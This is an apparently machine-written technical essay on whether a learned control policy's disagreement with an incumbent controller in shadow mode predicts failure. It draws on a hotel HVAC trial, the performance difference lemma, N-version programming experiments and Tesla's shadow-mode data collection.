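# Disagreement with an incumbent controller as an early warning for learned policies

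## Learned policies, incumbent controllers and what a comparison is for

A controller reads measurements from a machine and sets its valves, motors or steering in response. Some controllers are people, and most of the rest follow rules written by an engineer. Engineers now replace some controllers of both kinds with rules that a computer has learned. Before switching, they often leave the old controller running the machine and record what the new one would do differently. They take a large difference as a warning that the new controller may be unreliable. The warning's usefulness depends on what the old controller is and how the engineers plan to use the comparison.

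### A hotel's cooling valves

A hotel, for example, may cool its rooms with chilled water. A valve on each air-conditioning unit sets the flow, and a proportional-integral (PI) loop moves the valve. The loop adds two terms, one proportional to the current gap between measured and desired temperature, the other to the gap accumulated over time. Technicians choose the two constants of proportionality once, when they commission the building. Loops of this kind are cheap and well understood. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, list nonlinear behaviour, slow response and change over time among the things that limit them.

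*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned replacement for such loops. The replacement has run on 104 units in one hotel since 19 September 2026 but has not moved any valves.

Every five minutes, the system assembles a *state* of 21 numbers for each unit, including temperatures, humidity, the valve's current position, the weather and the time of day. The *action* is a valve position between 0 and 100%. A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action. Strictly speaking, the PI loop is also a policy, but a *learned policy* is one produced by training on data or by trial and error. The *incumbent* is the controller currently in use.

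In *shadow mode* the learned policy receives the live state and computes an action, the computer logs it, and nothing carries it out. (*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses the same phrase for a way of training a policy with the help of a conventional controller, which is a different thing.) *Disagreement* is the measured difference between the two actions at the same moment. For a single valve it is simply

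d = |π(s) − b(s)|

where s is the state, π the learned policy and b the incumbent. To summarise d over many units and days, Ali and colleagues use its median, its 90th percentile and the share of cases in which the two actions lie within 10 percentage points of each other. One of the 21 inputs is a hint from a conventional control rule, so some of the agreement may be copying.

Suppose that at two o'clock the loop sets a valve to 40% and the learned policy proposes 55%. The valve stays at 40%, and five minutes later the policy makes its next proposal for the room at the temperature that 40% produced. If the valve had been set to 55%, the room would have been a little cooler, and the policy would have made its next proposal from a different state. After an hour the two histories could differ considerably. The *logged states* are those recorded while the incumbent was in control. The policy's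 *own states* are those it would bring about if it controlled the valve, and shadow mode does not record them.

An *open-loop test* scores proposed actions on logged states, so the actions have no consequences. In a *closed-loop test*, a simulator or the real plant carries out the actions, and they affect what happens next. (Control engineers also call a controller open-loop when it works without feedback, but here the term describes the test.) Scores from the two tests diverge, and the first reason Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* is that each test scores the policy on a different distribution of states. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop test cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from a mistake. Shadow mode is an open-loop test, even though it runs on live data.

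Subtracting one controller's action from another's only works if the two are the same kind of quantity. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways to use a learned policy in a building: it can tune the constants of an existing loop, replace the loop, work with a model-based planner, or choose the temperature targets that the loop tracks. In the hotel, both controllers output a valve position, so the subtraction is easy. A policy that only chose targets would have to be compared with whoever chooses them now, because comparing valve positions would mix the policy's choices with the behaviour of the loop that follows them.

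### What the incumbent can be asked

The PI loop is a formula, so anyone who has its constants can compute its action in any state, including simulated states and those the learned policy reaches. The calculation also needs the accumulated error, which is stored in the loop's memory rather than in the sensor readings. When the loop runs without control of the valve, it keeps adding up an error it cannot correct, and its output drifts to one extreme. Engineers call this windup, and they have to limit or reset the sum before they can meaningfully compare the loop's output with the learned policy's.

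An earlier software version can usually handle the same cases as the new one, provided someone has kept it running and still supplies the inputs it expects. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes how engineers do this for online services. They copy live traffic to the new version, send users only the old version's responses, and compare the two sets. In robotics, the earlier version may itself be a learned policy. Many such policies, including those in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), sample their actions from a learned distribution. Two runs of the same version from the same state will then differ somewhat, and an engineer needs to know by how much before interpreting a difference between versions.

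Human incumbents are much harder to compare against than software. Tesla has compared features in shadow mode with both its existing Autopilot software and its customers' own driving, as Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2018. Engineers can rerun the software on the same input, but for the driver they have only a log of what he or she did. People also act on memory, not just the present state, so the same person may respond differently to the same situation twice, a point that *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) raises about human teachers of robots. The log records only one of the actions the driver might reasonably have taken in each situation, and nothing about states the driver never reached.

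Asking the person in real time does not fully solve this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people depend on feedback from the machine they are steering and give poorer answers when their choices never take effect. They add that a human expert has information the learned policy lacks. A driver who slows down for something outside the camera's view will disagree with a policy that relies on that camera.

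In slow processes, operators can judge a learned policy's proposals, which is easier than supplying an action for a situation they do not control. At a Japanese chemical plant of ENEOS Materials, operators adjusted two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. For six months they reviewed a learned policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. This was no longer pure shadow mode, because the accepted proposals moved the valves.

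### Three uses of the same number

Engineers use disagreement to decide whether to release a policy, to choose which recordings to keep for training, and to raise an alarm during operation. Each use has a different standard for a good result, even if the calculation is the same.

The first use of a comparison is to screen policies for release. Screening succeeds if the policies that pass go on to work when they have control, and the ones that fail would not have. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that let candidate policies act on a real robot before adopting or rejecting them. On one task it adopted the candidate, and success in separate tests rose from 35% to 70%. On another it rejected the candidate, and success stayed at 40%. Screening by disagreement would have to reach the same decisions without giving the candidate control,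 which requires open-loop scores to predict closed-loop results. For driving, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic evidence that the usual trajectory scores do not.

Shadow mode can still catch faults that a laboratory test misses, because live inputs arrive with live timing. In an experiment from *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), isolated tests of software upgrades found no cases of unstable retrying, while a shadow stage found eight per run. Such a fault would show up whether or not the incumbent's actions were good.

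Disagreement can be a less reliable signal and still help in choosing what to record. A test fleet produces far more data than anyone can store, and most of it is routine. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, class shadow mode among the error-based triggers, which start a recording when behaviour departs from what was expected. They judge the resulting dataset by whether it is relevant to the task, balanced, diverse and free of near-copies. A disagreement in which both actions were fine may still be a useful recording. However, a trigger of this type responds only to the present moment, regardless of what the dataset already holds, so a thousand disagreements at one awkward junction can produce a thousand nearly identical clips.

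An alarm has the strictest requirements. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) separate two of them for robot arms. The first is ranking, measured as how often a failing run reaches a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The second is the false-alarm rate on successful runs, which they aim to hold at 10%. Moving the threshold changes the false-alarm rate but not the ranking, so calibration cannot fix a signal that ranks badly.

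An alarm must also come early enough to use, and the same work shows how easily a test can hide a late one. In one set of simulated tasks, every failing run lasted until the time limit. A monitor that tracked only elapsed time would have flagged every failure, with false alarms on about 10% of successes. When Jadhav and colleagues counted scores only up to the length of the shortest successful run, that monitor's ranking score fell to exactly 0.5.

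Confusing these uses leads to bad thresholds. The hotel's 104 units, at 288 five-minute cycles a day, yield nearly 30,000 comparisons daily. If 1% of them crossed a threshold, that would be about 300 events. A recording system could easily store them, but no building engineer would keep investigating 300 alarms a day. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017), which used a neural network to check Tesla's Autopilot, treated finding unusual cases offline and bringing the human driver back in when needed as separate purposes from the start. An online alarm can also trigger a gate, a rule that decides at each moment which controller acts.

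### Why engineers like the signal

Disagreement with an incumbent controller is appealing partly because it can be computed from two controllers and a stream of inputs, without first collecting failures. Many monitors learn from examples of failure, and Xu and colleagues describe gathering a full set of them as slow, expensive and sometimes infeasible. Even on a task as simple as placing a square on a peg, they show the robot dropping the square early, dropping it late, leaving it tilted, or never picking it up. But the saving is smaller than it looks, because failures are still needed to find out how often a large disagreement precedes one.

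Disagreement can also be measured from the two systems' outputs alone. Fridman and colleagues needed only the steering angles, with no knowledge of how either system worked. By contrast, the monitor that Jadhav and colleagues built reads the internal activations of the robot's policy, which a supplier may not expose and which change when the policy changes.

The policy's mistakes can't harm the plant as long as the policy is cut off from it. In the hotel, two independent locks prevent the policy from writing commands, and Ali and colleagues checked that no command to the building traced back to it. Early in their shadow trial, the policy swung between extreme valve positions on fan-coil units, a class of equipment absent from its training. In a separate replay of recorded data, a policy trained with an early version of their newer method drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the incumbent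 while its internal estimate of future reward was stuck at its limit. That policy was broken, and its distance from the incumbent was a fair sign of it.

### The trouble with a policy that is meant to be better

The hotel's PI loop responds only to temperature error. The learned policy, at least on the larger units, was trained for both comfort and low energy use. It should differ from the loop where those aims conflict. A policy that copied the loop everywhere would pass any disagreement test but save no energy.

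Ordinary software testing rarely has this problem. Diffy, a comparison tool that Microsoft discusses, is based on the premise that if two versions give similar responses to a large and varied set of requests, the new one has introduced no fault. That is reasonable for a rewrite that should leave behavior unchanged, but similarity is the wrong target for a controller bought as an improvement.

Two answers can also differ without either being wrong. Fridman and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks on 50,000 pictures and found that their first choices differed on 11,645. If each disagreement counts as an alarm, the alarm's *precision* is the share of those pictures that the main network got wrong. Precision was 62.4% when only the network's first choice counted, but fell to 22.2% for the same pictures when a correct label anywhere in its top five was enough. The standard is usually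 fairly loose for valve positions and steering angles, where a range of values can be acceptable.

The same pattern of disagreement can also accompany either a better or a worse outcome. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned policy for a factory heating network. Both in simulation and in the real factory, the policy kept the heat store constantly active and left one of two generators idle, which was very different from what the rule-based incumbent did. In simulation, the policy cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a three-day real trial, its costs were 8.6 cents against the incumbent's 8.3, and the supply temperature fell further short of its target. At the ENEOS plant, by contrast, the learned policy used about 40% less steam than manual control, according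 to an account sponsored by the project's technology partner, and it could hardly have done so by repeating the operators' valve settings.

One remedy is to give the difference a sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes doing this for communication networks by predicting the cost of each action and subtracting the incumbent's from the learned policy's, so that a positive result means the learned policy looks riskier. The result depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which has the least evidence about actions the incumbent never took. Ali and colleagues use a more modest test. Among departures of at least 5 percentage points, they count the share that go in the physically right direction, such as a wider valve for a room that is too warm. This can expose a policy that moves the valves the wrong way, but it cannot show whether 55% was a better setting than 40%. By their own account,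 this kind of evidence can establish that a policy is fit to take control, but showing that it does the job better requires a pilot in which it moves the valves.

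## What a disagreement rate can and cannot prove

If engineers know how often the incumbent is wrong, they can use the disagreement rate to set an upper limit on how often the learned policy is wrong. The calculation only involves counting, so it works the same way for valves and steering wheels. The limit is loose, though, and covers only the logged states.

### Counting errors

Suppose that in each logged state every action is either right or wrong. The incumbent is wrong in 5% of the states, and the learned policy disagrees with it in 8%. Where they agree, the policy is wrong only if the incumbent is too, which can happen in at most 5% of states. Where they disagree, the policy could be wrong every time, which adds at most 8%. The policy therefore errs in at most 13% of the logged states. It would reach 13% if it were wrong in every state where they disagree and the incumbent were right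 in all of them.

The lower limit on the policy's error rate depends on whether a state can have more than one right action. If each state has only one, at least one controller is wrong wherever the two differ, so their error rates must add up to at least the 8% disagreement rate. The incumbent's error rate is 5%, so the policy's is at least 3%. The policy reaches that minimum if it corrects all of the incumbent's mistakes and makes new ones in another 3% of states. If several actions can be right, the differences in that last 3% may be harmless, and the policy may make no mistakes.

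A single line of bookkeeping lies behind these limits. Let n be the share of states in which only the new policy is wrong, and c the share in which it corrects the incumbent. States in which both are wrong count equally towards both error rates, so

policy's error rate = incumbent's error rate + n − c.

The disagreement rate is an upper bound on n + c, but the policy's merit depends on n − c. With 8% disagreement, n − c could be anywhere from −5 to +8 percentage points.

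A strict release threshold excludes policies much better than the incumbent as well as those much worse. Suppose the incumbent errs in 5% of states, and engineers accept only policies that differ from it in at most 1% of states. Every accepted policy then has an error rate between 4% and 6%. A policy that corrected all of the incumbent's mistakes would be rejected, because it would differ from the incumbent in at least 5% of states.

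The upper limit that a disagreement rate puts on a policy's error rate is nearly useless for rare and dangerous errors. Suppose the incumbent makes a dangerous mistake in one state in a million, and the policy disagrees with it in one state in a thousand. Based on these two rates alone, the policy could make dangerous mistakes about a thousand times as often as the incumbent.

The argument also works only if "agree" means "take the same action". In the hotel trial, two valve positions count as close when they are within 10 percentage points. If 45% is enough cooling for a room and 36% is not, the two controllers' positions can count as close when only one controller is wrong, and the 13% limit no longer holds. The incumbent's error rate also has to come from another source, because shadow mode does not measure it.

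### Counting consequences

Counting mistakes treats them all alike, but a controller's action matters mostly through its later effects. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved an identity, now called the performance difference lemma, that accounts for these effects.

They state it for rewards, and it works equally well for costs. Let V_b(s) be the total cost that the plant will run up from state s if the incumbent stays in control. Let Q_b(s, a) be the total if someone takes action a once and then hands control back to the incumbent. The *advantage* of a is the saving from that single departure:

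A_b(s, a) = V_b(s) − Q_b(s, a).

A negative advantage is a loss. Now let J be a controller's expected total cost from the start, with each later step weighted by a further factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Then

J(b) − J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × average of A_b(s, a),

where the average runs over the learned policy's own states and the actions it takes there, again with less weight on later steps. In words, the policy's gain over the incumbent is the average advantage of its actions in the states it brings about itself.

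The proof is mostly cancellation. Without discounting or randomness, the policy incurs a cost cₜ at step t and moves the plant from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁, so the advantage of that step is V_b(sₜ) − cₜ − V_b(sₜ₊₁). When these advantages are added up, the last term of each cancels the first term of the next. If the plant settles down, the total is V_b(s₀), the incumbent's total cost, minus the sum of the cₜ, the policy's total cost. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the discounted derivation and a version for runs of fixed length. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) states the lemma for a setting that includes linear systems with quadratic costs, the kind in the example below.

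A shadow log is not enough to compute the average in the lemma, because it contains neither the states the policy would reach if it were in control nor the consequences of its proposed actions.

### A system with one number

A very small system shows how much this matters. Let x be the distance from a target. At each step the controller chooses u, the distance becomes x + u, and the penalty is x² + u², where x² penalizes being off target and u² penalizes effort.

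The incumbent uses u = −0.2x, so it removes a fifth of the remaining distance to zero at each step. Starting from x = 1, the plant passes through 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. Each step adds 1.04x² to the cost, and x² is multiplied by 0.64 at each step, so the total cost is 1.04 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.89.

Any rule of the form u = −kx that brings x to zero has a total cost of (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²) from the same start. Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + k − 1 = 0, so the cost is lowest, at 1.62, when k is 0.618. Some other values of k give a much higher cost.

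| Policy | Difference from incumbent, per unit of x | Next state | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.2x (incumbent) | 0 | 0.8x | 2.89 |
| u = −0.618x | 0.418 | 0.382x | 1.62 |
| u = +0.218x | 0.418 | 1.218x | grows without limit |
| u = −1.286x | 1.086 | −0.286x | 2.89 |

In every state, the optimal policy differs from the incumbent by 0.418|x|, and so does the policy that makes the system diverge. In shadow mode, both would produce the series 0.418, 0.334, 0.268, 0.214, falling to 0.045 after ten steps because the incumbent is bringing x to zero. If the diverging policy were in control, x would instead grow from 1 to about 52 in twenty steps.

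The policy in the last row of the table is more than twice as far from the incumbent as either of them, but has the same cost as the incumbent.

The sign of the difference separates the optimal policy, which pushes harder towards the target, from the diverging one, which pushes away from it. Ali and colleagues used this kind of direction test in the hotel. But the test would miss u = −2.1x, which also pushes towards the target but diverges because it overshoots, first to −1.1x and then to 1.21x.

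The lemma gives the correct gain in all of these cases. For the optimal policy, one step has a cost of 1.382x² and leaves the plant at 0.382x. From there, the incumbent would add 0.421x², for a total of 1.803x². The total would be 2.889x² if the incumbent had acted throughout, so the advantage is 1.085x². The values of x² over the states the policy visits add up to 1.171. The gain is therefore 1.085 × 1.171 = 1.27, which equals the difference between the incumbent's total cost of 2.89 and the optimal policy's 1.62.

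Suppose an engineer knows the advantages but sums them over the logged states. Over those states, x² sums to 2.778 because the incumbent reduces the distance slowly. The predicted reduction in cost is 3.02, which is more than the incumbent's total cost, so the new policy's predicted cost is negative. This happens because the engineer has counted the new policy as removing the same distance repeatedly.

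*Muesli* (2021), a paper on training methods, expresses the true gain as this logged-state sum plus a correction for the change in states. In the example, the correction is −1.74. For the diverging policy, the logged-state sum is a finite loss of 6.8, but the correction is unbounded.

The logged-state average does prove something if the policy gets only a little control. Suppose that at each step the learned policy chooses the action with probability α and the incumbent chooses it otherwise. Kakade and Langford show that the gain is at least

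(α / (1 − γ)) × (Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))),

where Ā is the policy's average advantage over the logged states, and ε is the largest expected gain or loss from its action in any single state. For a small enough α the first term wins, so a positive average on logged states guarantees an improvement.

With γ = 0.99, which means looking ahead about 100 steps, and ε five times Ā, the guarantee holds only while the policy chooses fewer than about one action in 900. For a full replacement (α = 1), the bracket becomes Ā − 2γε. Since Ā can never be larger than ε, the bracket is negative whenever γ is above one half, and the formula cannot guarantee an improvement, however high the logged-state average is. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state system can meet the bound exactly, so this limit is not just a weakness of the proof.

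### An incumbent with nothing left to improve

There is one case in which disagreement does measure loss. Let the incumbent be the optimal rule, u = −0.618x, with a cost of 1.618x² from any state x. If another policy takes some action u and then returns control, the total cost is

x² + u² + 1.618(x + u)² = 1.618x² + 2.618(u + 0.618x)².

The last bracket is the difference between the two actions. If we call this difference δ, a departure in either direction adds 2.618δ² to the cost. Doubling the departure quadruples the added cost, and no departure lowers the cost.

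By the lemma, the policy's total loss is the sum of these terms over its own states. If we swap the roles in the example, so that the optimal rule is in control and u = −0.2x runs in shadow mode, then δ = 0.418x. Summing over the shadow policy's own states gives a loss of 1.27, which matches the earlier gap, but summing over the logged states gives only 0.54. An engineer estimating the harm from the logged states would therefore underestimate it by more than half, even with a perfect incumbent.

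Something similar holds for most smooth cost functions, because a small change near the best action barely affects the total cost. It can fail when the best action is at a limit. For example, if a valve should be fully closed, opening it slightly may raise the cost in proportion to the opening.

Disagreement with the incumbent is most reliable as a measure of loss when the new policy has the least to gain. But engineers seldom replace a controller they believe to be optimal, and a wide range of departures from a badly tuned one would improve performance. In the example, the incumbent with k = 0.2 performs worse than a controller with any k between 0.2 and 1.286.

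### Mistakes that both controllers make

A disagreement rate can mislead even when every disagreement is interpreted correctly, because it leaves out mistakes that both controllers make in the same way.

A policy can have a low disagreement rate and still make many errors, most simply by copying the incumbent. Engineers often train a policy to reproduce the incumbent's logged actions. If the training succeeds completely, disagreement on the logged states is zero and the policy's error rate on them is the same as the incumbent's, whether that is 5% or 50%.

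A faulty input has the same effect without any copying. Suppose a room sensor in the hotel reads two degrees too low. Both controllers leave the valve nearly shut because the room seems cool, and the guest is too hot. If each controller's action equals the right action plus a shared error plus an error of its own, subtracting one action from the other removes the shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar result for panels of automated judges. An error common to all the judges can leave disagreement low while the risk is high, and nobody can identify that error from the scores without an outside reference or extra assumptions. For controllers, the reference might be a second thermometer, or a person who checks some of the cases where the controllers agree.

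How much a comparison misses depends on how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated. For two error rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true, but it holds for any two systems whose decisions are scored as right or wrong. Suppose a learned policy and the incumbent controller are each wrong in 5% of states, and make the same wrong choice whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of states, and disagreement exposes 95% of the policy's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1% of states, and disagreement exposes only 38%.

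### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that separate development would keep the correlation near zero. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some advocates also proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed. The method was in use by the 1980s, when the Airbus A310's slat and flap control continuously compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they differed by more than a threshold for a set time.

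*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and received fifteen worked examples. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults.

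All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures.

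Some pairs failed together much more often than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their separate rates, we would expect less than one shared failure.

The programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult, though they had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot the case of 180 degrees.

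Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected. They called the development process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow real diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA project that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA project had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which had rejected independence as well.

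One objection matters more for a disagreement alarm than it did in the original dispute. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the coincident errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable majority has also failed. That is a fair reply for a voting system, but two programs that fail with different wrong outputs would still set off an alarm, so the 1,255 coincident failures are an upper limit on the number a comparison would miss.

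Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, not that the method never works. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. In a million runs, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.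 Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the original specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought the specification did not cause the common faults in their own experiment. Comparing versions still helped, as a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

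### Correlated errors in learned systems

Besides sharing a specification, a learned policy and the incumbent controller often read the same sensors, and the policy may have learned from the incumbent's records.

In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often two learned classifiers made errors on the same records when grading the severity of computer-network events. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other looked up the most similar past cases. Each was wrong on a little under 20% of 82,332 records. Both were wrong on 13.4% of the records, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. In the system that combined them, 57% of all errors occurred where the two agreed. The classifiers used quite different methods but had the same inputs and training data.

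When McDonnell and colleagues enlarged the random forest, its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. Disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8%, and the share of errors that disagreement missed rose slightly. A falling disagreement rate can therefore accompany both a more accurate model and a less useful alarm. The change was small, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Errors matched more often among the more accurate models.

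Recent driving benchmarks offer coarser evidence because they score whole scenarios. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), three learned planners scored between 1.2 and 1.5 out of 100 on leaving a parking space, while a rule-based planner scored 100. Two of the learned planners might have disagreed little with each other, but the rule-based planner would have had to act differently from them to succeed. An incumbent that works on different principles is probably a better check on a learned system than an earlier version of that system.

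Even controllers built on different principles can fail in the same situation. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. In a scenario that required avoiding crashed cars, each planner scored zero on its own, but the combination scored 29.8, which suggests that they did not fail in identical ways. In *Fail2Drive* (2026), every model tested failed when it encountered a wall printed with a picture of a road. The models usually fell back on following the lane in unfamiliar situations, so two of them could easily have agreed on the wrong action.

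Khan and Šiljak (2026) show in *Nothing to Disagree About* that disagreement can miss a change in the plant itself. They trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, and used the disagreement among the predictions as a warning. When they made the floor slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal size, but the disagreement fell to 0.77 times. The warning flagged only 2% of the slippery runs, although its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of normal ones. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change of friction did. All three networks based their predictions on where the block was and not on how it had responded to earlier pushes, so none of them adjusted for the new floor. The gap between the predicted and observed results did rise, to 2.08 times normal, because it compares the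 predictions with the block's actual motion and not with one another.

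## Running the policy in shadow mode and recording the comparison

A disagreement rate means little unless the log pairs the two controllers' actions correctly. If the learned policy receives its inputs a tenth of a second later than the incumbent, part of the measured difference comes from the equipment's delay. Recording the comparison reliably requires giving both controllers the same inputs, blocking the policy's outputs, logging both actions, and keeping a short history that the computer saves when a notable event occurs.

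### Setting up the recording

Both controllers should receive the same readings, each stamped with the time the sensor took it. The time of arrival is a poor substitute because it includes a delay that varies with network load. Sensors also have their own clocks, which drift apart. In *EDGAR*, Karle, Betz and colleagues (2023) describe a research car with ten cameras, six radars and four laser scanners. They required the whole sensor setup to support the Precision Time Protocol, a standard that keeps devices on a network in step with a master clock. In a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second would misplace a parked lorry by three metres. In a building, an error of a second hardly matters, but a temperature that the central computer last updated twenty minutes ago might matter.

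The next step is to block the policy's outputs. Denying the policy's program write access to the actuators is safer than using a software setting that disables its commands, because an update can reset the setting. Engineers can test the block by making the policy propose an extreme action while the machine is in a safe state and confirming that nothing moves. They should also look for indirect influence. A policy that shares a computer with the incumbent may slow the incumbent down, and a driver who can see the policy's proposals on a screen may start to follow them.

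At each time step, the log should record the state exactly as the policy received it, the actions of the policy and the incumbent controller, when each action was ready, and the software versions. It should record each action before and after any safety limit is applied. Otherwise, two controllers that propose very different valve positions can appear to agree because a limiter cut both to the same value.

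Each record of the actions needs only a time stamp and two numbers, or about 24 bytes, so ten records a second fill less than a megabyte an hour. Engineers can therefore keep the actions for the whole run, even if they discard most of the video. They need the uneventful stretches to calculate the rate of disagreement.

Video and laser scans are too bulky to store in full. The usual solution is a *ring buffer*, a fixed block of memory in which new data continually overwrite the oldest. When a trigger fires, the computer copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few more seconds. The buffer has to reach back to the cause of the disagreement. If a ball rolls into the road six seconds before the disagreement and the trigger takes another second to fire, the buffer must hold at least seven seconds of data to include the ball.

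A large difference between the two actions is the obvious trigger, and the next section covers how to measure it and where to set the threshold. *VVM*, a page from TU Darmstadt's Institute of Automotive Engineering on a German project to demonstrate the safety of highly automated cars, describes two approaches. One compares the path a human driver takes with the path an automated function would have chosen. The other detects surprises, for example by checking an earlier prediction against what happened next. The second can fire even when the two controllers agree, so it covers some cases that disagreement misses. Fraunhofer IESE's *Flyer Runtime Scenario Identification* proposes another filter, an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar data. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene.

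Engineers should also save some recordings at random. A log made only of clips triggered by disagreement contains no ordinary moments of agreement, so they can't use it to find mistakes that both controllers make.

### What Tesla has said about its shadow mode

Tesla has probably used shadow mode on more vehicles than anyone else, but its public statements leave much unexplained. In a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars ran features in shadow mode during normal driving, and that it analysed data the cars sent over the air from "billions of miles of driving".

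The same letter reported no autonomous-mode tests on California's public roads in the 2017 reporting year, and therefore no disengagements. The customers' cars were not autonomous vehicles under state law, so errors made by the shadow features would not have appeared in the state's disengagement figures.

After an owner gained access to the data leaving his car, Tesla confirmed only that it had begun to collect short video clips. CleanTechnica's *New Tesla Autopilot Software Update Increases Shadow Mode Data Collection* reported more broadly in 2017 that all Teslas built since October 2016 gathered data from every mile and shared it with the company. Neither the article nor Tesla's statement establishes that every car records a full comparison on every trip.

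In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how Tesla used shadow mode to improve a network. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Tesla's engineers had written 221 triggers to find scenes that might be useful for training. They ran a new network in shadow mode, observed its predictions, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data, and retrained the network. They went through this loop seven times before the release he described.

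The resulting dataset contained a million ten-second videos, about 2,800 hours in total, and took up 1.5 petabytes. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the footage would cover some 83,000 miles, a tiny fraction of the billions of miles in the letter. Each clip took up about 1.5 gigabytes, which helps explain why the company relied on triggers.

The talk also described a different comparison from the one in the letter. The network recognised objects and estimated their distance and speed from camera images, and Tesla checked its output offline using human labellers, older radar sensors and much larger networks. These checks can reveal that a network has missed a lorry, but not how often Tesla's software would have steered or braked differently from the driver. Neither the letter nor the account of the talk gives that rate. The latest of these statements dates from 2021, so they do not establish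 what Tesla records today.

### When the virtual car leaves the real one behind

A triggered clip shows what happened after the incumbent's action, but engineers often want to know what would have happened if the policy had been driving. One way to find out is to let the policy drive a virtual car that starts in the same place as the real one.

The virtual car soon separates from the real one. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the driver holds a steady speed, it is one metre behind after one second, nine after three and 25 after five. All the sensors are on the real car. If they detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead at the three-second mark, the pedestrian is 49 metres ahead of the virtual car. A policy that received the raw measurement would react as if the pedestrian were nine metres too close.

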